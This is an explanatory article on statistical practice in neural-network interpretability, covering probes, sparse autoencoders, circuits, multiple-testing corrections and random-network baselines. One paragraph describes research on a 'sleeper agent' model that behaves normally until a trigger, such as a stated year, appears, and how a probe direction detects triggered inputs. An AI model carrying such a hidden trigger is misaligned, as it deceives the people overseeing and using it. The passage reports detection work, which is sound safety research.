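# Statistical methods for analysing the internals of neural networks

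## Networks, samples and statistical tests: the background

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Its builders choose the training procedure that sets these numbers, but they do not choose what the finished network computes, and usually they do not know. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by recording and altering the network's internal activity while it runs. They report, for example, that a layer holds information about grammar, or that a small group of components picks out the right name in a sentence. Such reports nearly always rest on a sample of inputs, and often on a search through thousands of candidates. Statistical methods help researchers judge how strongly the evidence supports these reports. The methods include hypothesis tests, resampling, corrections for many comparisons, and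 estimators for the shape and dimension of the data.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test bed, the list has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer makes two additions to the vector h at every position:

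h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention carries information from one position to another, for instance from a noun to a later pronoun. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately, and the term "neuron" usually refers to one of its units. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives. The vector at any depth therefore equals the starting vector plus everything that the earlier components have contributed, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A researcher can separate this sum into its parts and examine what each component added.

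A network's weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay fixed once training ends. An activation is the number that a unit inside the network outputs for a given input, so it changes from input to input. A representation is the vector of activations at one layer for one input or token.

### What the claims are about

Early work studied single neurons, but many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to describe. A popular explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, though Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis. Most claims now concern one of four other objects.

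A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a representation. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a prediction, such as "noun" or "verb". The researcher has to choose the property beforehand and supply labelled examples.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each representation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ Dz. Here D holds the directions, z gives the strength of each, and nearly all the entries of z are zero. In the basic version, training minimises

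‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the error of reconstruction, the second is the summed size of the entries of z, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as h has numbers. Each direction is a candidate feature, meaning a direction or pattern that is claimed to stand for something in the input. To put a name to it, a person or another model examines the texts on which the direction is most active and proposes a label. Nothing in the training formula refers to meaning, so the label is a guess that needs its own test.

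A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a task. The tasks tend to be small, like completing a sentence with a year later than the one already mentioned. To check a circuit, researchers use ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and observing what changes. If they ablate everything outside the circuit and the network still behaves much as before, the circuit has high faithfulness.

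The remaining claims concern the geometry of representations, the shape that many of these vectors form together. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and the length of a representation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples and call the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. For example, if the vectors for the twelve months lie on a ring, no single direction describes the ring, but one coordinate is enough to locate a point on it, even when each vector has 768 numbers. Such a ring is a manifold of intrinsic dimension one.

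### Where chance comes in

Neural networks are an unusual subject for statistics because it isn't obvious what there is to be uncertain about. A trained network is deterministic, so the same weights and input give the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A chatbot's answers vary because the software around the network draws the next token at random from the network's probabilities. The network is also fully observable, so a researcher can record every activation, change any of them and run the network again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistical habits, describes this access as an advantage over other sciences.

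Statistical uncertainty about a network's internals comes mostly from the choice of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) explain this for circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For one sentence and one altered version of it, a component's effect can be computed exactly. The researcher runs the network normally, runs it again with that component's activation taken from the altered sentence, and subtracts one output score from the other. Repeating the calculation gives the same number, but the number differs from sentence to sentence, and a claim about a task covers every sentence in which the task comes up. The researcher therefore estimates the average over all those sentences from a finite dataset. The exact effects that Méloux and colleagues computed for GPT-2 small on one standard task varied a great deal between inputs from the same source. Interventions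 raise the same problem, since a large network allows far more of them than anyone can try.

Training is another source of random variation. It starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so a different seed gives a different network. This does not affect claims about one particular published model, but it matters very much for claims about what transformers of some kind learn, because the sample size for those claims is the number of networks trained, which is often one.

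The analysis itself also introduces randomness. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and Barez and colleagues note that its training is sensitive to them. Researchers split the data for a probe at random, and some circuit methods create the altered input by adding random noise. Analysts also make choices that are not random, such as whether to combine scores by their mean or their median. Méloux and colleagues distinguish the two, using "variance" for the change that comes from resampling the data and "robustness" for sensitivity to the analyst's choices.

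Finally, researchers sometimes introduce randomness deliberately. They build networks with random weights, or circuits out of random components, to see what results a method gives when there is nothing to find.

An error bar normally covers only one of these sources. If it comes from resampling test sentences, the network and the probe stay fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with a second training run.

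### A probe that is right 54 per cent of the time

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on one layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. She then tests it on 1,000 new sentences, half of them positive, and it gets 540 right, compared with about 500 for guessing.

The estimand, the quantity she wants to find, is the probe's accuracy over all the sentences she might have drawn. Her estimator, the procedure for approximating that quantity from the sample, is the share of answers the probe gets right. Here it gives 54 per cent.

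An estimator is biased if its average over many repeated samples differs from the estimand. This one is unbiased as long as the test sentences are drawn at random and were not used to build the probe. If she had scored the probe on its own training sentences, the result would tend to be too high. The same would happen if she tried all twelve layers on the same 1,000 sentences and reported the best score, because the best score is likely to be partly due to chance.

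Variance measures how much the estimate would scatter from one sample to the next. Its square root is the standard error, which for a proportion is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points. The formula assumes that the sentences are independent. Ten sentences from the same review would be worth fewer than ten from different ones. To halve the standard error she would need four times as many sentences.

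The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the probe's true accuracy is 50 per cent. The observed 54 per cent is about 2.5 standard errors above that. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is about 0.012 here, counting results at least as far from 500 in either direction. She rejects the null hypothesis, following the common convention of doing so when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the probe is guessing, but that probability also depends on how plausible guessing was beforehand.

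A 95 per cent confidence interval runs about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from roughly 51 to 57 per cent. The 95 per cent means that, over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy. For most purposes the interval is more useful than the p-value, because it shows that the effect is probably real but small.

Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. If the true accuracy is 54 per cent, a test on 1,000 sentences will detect the difference from chance about seven times in ten. A test on 100 sentences will detect it only about one time in ten, so failing to detect a difference would be very weak evidence that there is none.

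The probe can therefore read the property off the representation slightly better than chance, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues give several ways a probe can succeed when the network doesn't use the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. To show use, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the information and checking whether the output changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this gap between decoding and use among the field's basic errors, as a mismatch between estimand and claim. Testing the probe on 100,000 sentences would give a very precise estimate of its accuracy but no more evidence about what the network does with the information.

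Decodability is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a statement that the year is 2024. When inputs were scored by projection onto a single direction, a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The projection is therefore a good way to detect triggered inputs to this model, whether or not the direction plays any part in the behaviour.

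A commenter on Jessica's *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, made a more general complaint about calculations like these. The commenter argued that error bars cover only sampling error and that systematic error is typically larger, so precise intervals lend "a facade of rigor" to claims that reach too far. The commenter is right that the 1.6 points cover only sampling error. They don't account for wrong labels or the possibility that the probe fails on anything other than film reviews. An interval is still worth reporting, with a statement of what it covers, because without one a reader could not tell 54 per cent on 1,000 sentences from 54 per cent on 50.

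### The dead salmon

The probe example involved a single test, but researchers who look inside networks often run thousands. The best-known warning about running so many tests comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen and divides the scan into small blocks called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical volume. In a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues described scanning a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They then tested, for each voxel, whether the signal differed between the photograph and rest periods.

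At a threshold of p < 0.001, with no correction for the number of tests, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. When there is no real effect, about one voxel in a thousand passes that threshold, so chance alone would produce about eight. Neighbouring voxels also tend to rise and fall together, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives come in clumps that look like brain regions. After the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

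Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he wanted to reach the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected results. In a longer paper, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* for 2008 and found that 193 had corrected their results. At one conference poster session, 9 out of 42 had. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, which is awarded for research that makes people laugh and then think.

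Interpretability researchers cite the dead salmon study partly because they face the same multiple-testing problem, with as many neurons, layers and features to test in a network as there are voxels in a scan. A closer parallel is that several of their methods return plausible explanations for untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small demonstration using BERT, a language model from Google, with its weights replaced by random numbers. The paper reports running 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and testing for correlations between each sentence's sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple testing. A probe on the same layers also predicted sentiment with some success.

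The comparison with the dead salmon holds only for the correlations, which a standard correction should remove, according to the paper. The probe is a harder case because a network with random weights still passes on information about the words it receives, in scrambled form, whereas a dead fish gives the scanner only noise. A probe can pick up some of that information, so its accuracy can be far above chance even when it reveals nothing that the network learned in training.

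## Stating a claim about a network so that it can be tested

The claim that a certain neuron detects mentions of the Titanic could mean that the neuron fires on most passages about the ship, that it fires on little else, or that the network would write worse about the ship without it. Each meaning needs its own experiment, and a neuron could pass one and fail the others. Claims that "this part of the network does X" are usually ambiguous in this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, proposes a framework that requires researchers to specify which meaning they intend.

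### Queries, explanations and errors

The framework starts from a network and a distribution of inputs that bring out the behaviour of interest, such as arithmetic prompts. Together they make up the system C. A query q is any well-defined question about C. To answer some queries a researcher only has to watch the network ("how often does this neuron fire?"), while others call for an intervention ("what would the output be if this activation were zero?"). The researcher then chooses three things:

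- μ, a probability distribution over queries, which fixes what the explanation has to account for and how much each question counts
- E, the class of admissible explanations, for example linear probes, circuits or one-line descriptions
- D, a measure of the error between the network's true answer to a query and the answer that the explanation gives

An explanation e is then a simplified model of the network, with its own answer Sₑ(q) to each query. Its risk is the expected error:

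L(e) = 𝔼[ D( q(C), Sₑ(q) ) ]

where 𝔼 is the average over queries drawn from μ. The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest risk. Nobody can compute L exactly, because there are too many queries to ask and often too many inputs to run for each one, so the researcher estimates it from a sample of both.

Suppose the Titanic neuron fires on 1 in 100 passages of ordinary text. Each query asks whether it fires on a given passage. Each explanation is a one-line description, which a judge reads before answering yes or no, and a wrong answer counts as an error of 1. With the description "fires on mentions of the Titanic", the judge is right 95 per cent of the time, both on passages where the neuron fires and on passages where it doesn't. If μ draws passages from ordinary text, this description has a risk of 0.05 and "never fires" has a risk of 0.01, so "never fires" counts as the better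 explanation. If μ draws half its passages from those that make the neuron fire, the Titanic description is much better, because its risk is still 0.05 while the risk of "never fires" rises to 0.50.

No choice of μ, E and D is correct for every purpose, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that a researcher could pick one that favours an explanation they already prefer. The paper asks only that researchers report their choice. Once that choice is fixed, the network determines which explanation has the lowest risk.

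Several familiar measures already fit this pattern, although convention usually makes the choices.

| Measure | Queries (μ) | Explanations (E) | Error (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Observe a representation and ask for the input's label | Linear maps | 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one |
| Circuit faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit and ask for the output | Subgraphs of the network | KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ |
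| Interchange-intervention accuracy | Swap part of a representation between two inputs and ask for the output | Ways of matching the steps of an algorithm to parts of the network | 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one |

Interchange-intervention accuracy comes from causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to implement a simpler algorithm. Suppose someone proposes that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two, and that certain directions in one layer hold this intermediate sum. A researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the part of that layer's representation along those directions with its value from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If the proposal is right, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12. The accuracy, equal to 1 − L, is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output. Papers typically report it without an error bar, although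 it depends on a finite sample of input pairs and often on a partly random search for the directions.

### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that people tend to lump together as "fragility". Collecting more inputs helps with only one, estimation error. This is the gap between the result from a particular sample, seed and set of analysis settings and the result the researcher would get without those accidents. The term also covers missing corrections for multiple tests. Standard statistical practice deals with most estimation error.

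A poor explanation class, or misspecification, is a different problem. If E contains only single directions, even the best of them will describe a ring of month vectors badly, however many texts the researcher collects. The risk of the best member of E is called the residual risk. Researchers could turn the dispute over the linear representation hypothesis into a measurement of residual risk, with E as the class of linear features.

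Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well, for example when a network has two pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. A method will normally return one of these explanations, and readers will take it for the only one. The paper calls this problem non-identifiability and treats it as the deepest of the four, because a more precise estimate of the risk does not distinguish between the explanations. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

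Finally, researchers may measure a different quantity from the one in their claim, as when they cite a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses a property. The demonstration on a randomised BERT had both this mismatch and estimation error. Comparing the trained network with a random one catches many such mismatches.

### Do 70 per cent of neurons have one meaning?

A public argument in late 2026 shows how much these choices matter. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American AI start-up, argues in his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Much of the field, including Cammarata, had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

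GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that he took a random sample of 500 and, working with AI tools, judged that about 70 per cent had just one main meaning. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, so the 95 per cent interval for sampling error runs from about 66 to 74 per cent. A sample of 5,000 would narrow it to about 69 to 71 per cent, but would not settle the argument over what "one main meaning" is and who decides.

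Cammarata allows a neuron's meaning to branch. One of his examples first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as related growth from a single starting point. The field's best-known example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped contours. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Several of the examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

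Cammarata says the share depends on what one views as "one thing" and how far down the list of weaker activations one looks. His essay includes a Titanic neuron whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but he kept a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata also changes the unit of counting from neurons to "poles". A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only 81 per cent of neurons, and many of those neurons would have a different job for each sign. The 90 per cent figure therefore can't be compared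 directly with the 70 per cent for GPT-2 XL.

The comparison with earlier work needs similar care. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by what he calls its most generous measure. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the method, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored a short explanation of every neuron. Just over 1,000 explanations, covering about 0.3 per cent of the neurons, scored at least 0.8, meaning they accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The choice of criterion therefore changed the result about fivefold within a single project. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7 and 70 per cent figures at least concern the same network, but the tools and the question both changed. GPT-4 could have failed in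 2023 to describe a neuron that had one clear meaning.

The grader is probably the largest unknown. A person or a model who looks for a common thread in a set of texts will sometimes find one that isn't there. To measure how often, a researcher could mix the top texts of two unrelated neurons and ask the same grader whether the mixture has one main meaning. Suppose the grader says yes to a share f of these mixtures and always recognises a neuron that really has one meaning. An observed share p then corresponds to a true share of

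(p − f) / (1 − f)

If p = 0.70, the true share is 68 per cent when the grader is fooled 5 per cent of the time (f = 0.05) and 40 per cent when the grader is fooled half the time (f = 0.50). Both values of f are made up, but the gap between the results is more than three times as wide as the sampling interval. Hindustan Times gives no baseline of this kind for the 70 per cent.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which largely changes the question. They accept that whether a neuron has "one meaning" can depend on what counts as a single concept, and instead study what each neuron does in its circuits in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They conclude that most neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. The paper includes baselines with random directions, but a baseline for this model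 can't be used to calibrate a grader's verdicts on GPT-2 XL.

Tigges and colleagues also test whether written descriptions of neurons support predictions, which is close to what the framework means by an explanation. Given a neuron's description, a judge model was 95 per cent accurate at telling random text from passages that make the neuron fire. Random text is an easy contrast, though. For a Titanic neuron, the description "ships" might do nearly as well as a more specific one, and passages about other shipwrecks would be a harder test. The team got a stronger result by ablating neurons and then putting back activations that a model had simulated from the descriptions alone. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that any such repair could have undone.

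*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes computer security with the Bible if it is judged by its inputs, but has a single function if it is judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have many meanings on different occasions.

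inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, takes up a different finding by Tigges and colleagues, that a model needs few of its neurons at any one time. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they tested had raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The post reports how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models look cleaner by the share and messier by the count.

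Nanda also worries, in Hindustan Times's paraphrase, that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it, because a neuron for pointed objects could play a part in something dangerous when it fires together with another neuron. In the framework's terms, μ would have to include queries about combinations of neurons. A count of neurons with one meaning includes no such queries, so Nanda's worry would still apply even if every neuron really had only one meaning.

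### Objections to the statistical framing

Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics to them, and Cammarata's essay makes a good case for this. He blames the apparent muddle in InceptionV1's last layer on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If he is right, a confidence interval around the old result would have precisely described a problem that better engineering removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counters that many of the field's better methods, such as probes with limited capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Researchers also still have to score the old and new tools on the same measure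 to show that the new one is better.

A realist objects that a network runs one particular algorithm, regardless of what anyone asks about it. On this view, μ and E describe the researcher's interests, and an explanation is either true or false. Full access to the weights makes this view more attractive for neural networks than in neuroscience. A realist can accept the framework without giving up this view, but identifying the true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the others, which is again the problem of identifiability. Preferring the simplest explanation eliminates some candidates but doesn't always leave only one. The paper cites work in which many incompatible circuits remained even after selection for both faithfulness and small size.

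Engineers may care only whether an explanation is useful, for example in catching harmful text, and not whether it is true or unique. The paper shares this pragmatism but points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce dead salmons if it has no baseline and no error bars. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used keyword search as a baseline. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Without the baseline, a reader couldn't tell whether looking inside the model had helped.

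Bordt and colleagues (2025) treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, without a causal framework, in the way that a mean or a correlation describes a dataset. This view is appealingly modest, since nobody expects a mean to reveal the process that produced the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts it for queries that only involve observation. For example, a neuron's average activation on plural nouns is a good summary. But the claim that the neuron makes the network choose a plural verb is about what would happen under an intervention, and no summary of undisturbed activity can establish that on its own.

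The last objection is that requiring a hypothesis in advance would stifle exploration. Cammarata found his V-shapes by opening a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and wondering for a few seconds what one thing they might share. He had no μ, E or D in mind. The paper agrees that its framework is not meant for work that generates hypotheses, and it also exempts studies of what people understand from an explanation and systems with no fixed distribution of inputs. The exemption for exploration ends when the researcher reports the idea as a finding, because testing it requires images other than the ones that suggested it, such as V-shaped flames and rounded objects. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron responds to the flames and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

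## Testing whether a probe or feature shows something learned in training

A probe can predict sentiment even from a randomised BERT's activations, so some or all of a probe's success on the trained model may not come from training. To find out how much, researchers compare the trained network with null models, which are networks or datasets built to lack the claimed structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a hypothesis test.

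### The Monte Carlo test

The researcher first picks a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences. She then builds B null models and runs the whole analysis on each, which includes training a new probe every time. If she tried several probe settings on the real network and kept the best, she has to do the same for every null model, or the real network gets a head start. The p-value is

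p = (1 + number of null values of T at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose the probe scores 80 per cent on the trained network, and 3 of 100 random networks do as well or better. Then p = 4/101 ≈ 0.04.

The formula is valid for any B if the trained network is exchangeable with the null models under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping the networks around would not change the probabilities of the scores. The trained network is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 19 null models, it has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first, and coming first gives p = 0.05. The chance of a p-value at or below any threshold is no higher than the threshold. Ties only make the p-value larger. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network as one of the draws. Without it, a researcher with ten null models could report a p-value of zero.

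More null models give the test more power and finer-grained p-values, but it controls the false positive rate even with a few.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested. For example, training changes the size of the weights, so a statistic that depends on the size of the activations could separate trained from random networks for that reason alone. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. On several measures, these random networks resembled the trained network more closely than the same network at initialization did.

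### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different, so a p-value means little unless the researcher states which null model was used. In the table, "embeddings" are the vectors the network assigns to tokens before the first layer, and "blocks" are the layers that follow.

| Null model | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between inputs and labels | Can the probe predict the label at all? |
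| Control task | The meaning of the labels, though each word keeps one fixed label | How well could the probe do by memorising words? |
| Random weights throughout | Everything learned | Did training make the property easier to read? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Everything learned after the embeddings | Do the layers add to what the embeddings hold? |
| Rotated representations | Alignment with individual neurons | Is the claim about these neurons or about the layer as a whole? |
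| Earlier checkpoints | Whatever the network learned after that point | When in training did the property appear? |

The random-block null is easy to misread because embeddings are also trained, so a property already in them may well have been learned.

Rotating the representation is useless for testing most linear probes, because a probe on the rotated data can make exactly the same predictions. If R is the rotation, h the representation and w the probe's learned weights, then (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. Rotation is a good test of claims that single neurons are unusually easy to interpret, because it replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them. Such a claim fails if the mixtures are just as easy to interpret.

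The p-value formula doesn't suit earlier checkpoints because they come from a single training run in a fixed order, so they are neither independent draws nor exchangeable with the final network. Plotting the statistic against training time is more informative.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task from its own training examples, using the representation for little more than identifying each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word in a collection of text a random part-of-speech tag, drawn from the 45 real tags at roughly their real frequencies. If "dog" was tagged as an adverb, it kept that tag in every sentence, so a probe had to recognise each word and memorise its tag to do well. Ordinary label shuffling would give "dog" a different tag each time, leaving no consistent tag to memorise.

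Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang reported these figures, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

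The large MLP beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of limiting such probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Using far fewer hidden units worked better.

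Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

A weakness of this method is that accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model for the tags instead of training a separate classifier. It was 74.48 per cent accurate on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't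 contain information about random labels. Although the tags are assigned to words at random, a representation that preserves the identity of each word helps with the control task, because the probe then only has to learn which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is therefore useful as a warning about a particular probe but a poor basis for ranking very different ones.

High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than Barez and colleagues suggest, because the standard control task covers only one shortcut, memorising words. A probe that could use a different shortcut needs a different control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a representation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often,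 so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the real labels only among representations from the same position. A control probe can still use position, so if the real probe does better, the difference must come from something else.

The paper scores its probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (random guessing would give 0.5). All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

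When the target is a number, researchers can compare errors in place of accuracies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographic knowledge, uses

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better with real targets than with shuffled ones. The paper averages the control over ten shuffles. That gives a reasonable baseline, but as a Monte Carlo test ten shuffles could never produce a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

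### Three properties in trained and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the Monte Carlo test to three common probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each.

The first task was to predict whether a film review is positive or negative. Linear probes were applied to the average of the token representations in each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences and tenfold cross-validation. The probes on the trained model did far better than guessing at every layer. However, the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 copies with random weights at any layer, although the gap grew in the later layers.

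The part-of-speech probes used individual tokens from 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier research, and was significantly higher than for the random networks only in those layers. Even there, the margin over the random networks was much smaller than the margin over always guessing the most common tag.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from representations of their names in Pythia-160m, an open language model with 160 million weights. Here the null networks kept the trained embeddings but had random blocks. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. It was already about 0.45 in the embeddings. Random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained blocks scored slightly higher than the random ones. In the final layers, the trained model's score was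 about 25 standard deviations above those of the null networks.

That last figure is so large because it measures the gap in units of the scatter among random networks, which must have been tiny. The gain in R² better shows how much the trained blocks contribute, and it was modest. Most of the geographic information the probe could decode was already in the embeddings before any block had run.

The sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, so information about sentiment was present even though the probes did not beat those on a random network. The experiment failed to show that training had made this information easier to read.

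A random network is a hard baseline to beat because it preserves so much of its input. If a layer multiplies its input x by a random invertible matrix W, a linear probe can read from Wx everything it could read from x. A trained layer that passes sentiment along unchanged would do no better on this test, even if later layers depend on it. The test may also have lacked the power to detect a small gain, and the growing gap in the later layers hints that there was one. The paper suggests a contrasting task whose answer can't be read linearly from the words themselves. One candidate is identifying which of two people a pronoun refers to.

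### How many null models are enough

With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 ≈ 0.0099. BERT has 12 layers, so a researcher who tests each one needs to correct for 12 tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. No layer could have met this threshold, however far its score exceeded those of the random networks. The parts-of-speech result for the middle layers is therefore significant only when each layer is considered on its own.

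A p-value of 0.05/12 requires B + 1 to be at least 240, so the researcher needs at least 239 null networks. With 239, the trained network has to beat all of them. If she wants to allow one random network to match it, she needs 479.

Converting "25 standard deviations" into a tiny p-value assumes that the null scores follow a normal distribution far beyond the range of the 100 values observed, and 100 values are too few to check this. A sounder shortcut is to compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each null network. This takes a single test, so 100 null networks are enough, but a significant result shows only that at least one layer beats the null.

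A researcher testing a probe can feasibly use several hundred null networks, because random weights require no training. She only has to run each network on her sentences and fit a new probe.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap and colleagues applied the same comparison to sparse autoencoders, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of those models. Some of the randomised versions kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token never had the same vector twice.

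A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature from texts that activated it. Each description was scored by how well the model could use it to judge which further examples had the right tokens marked. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

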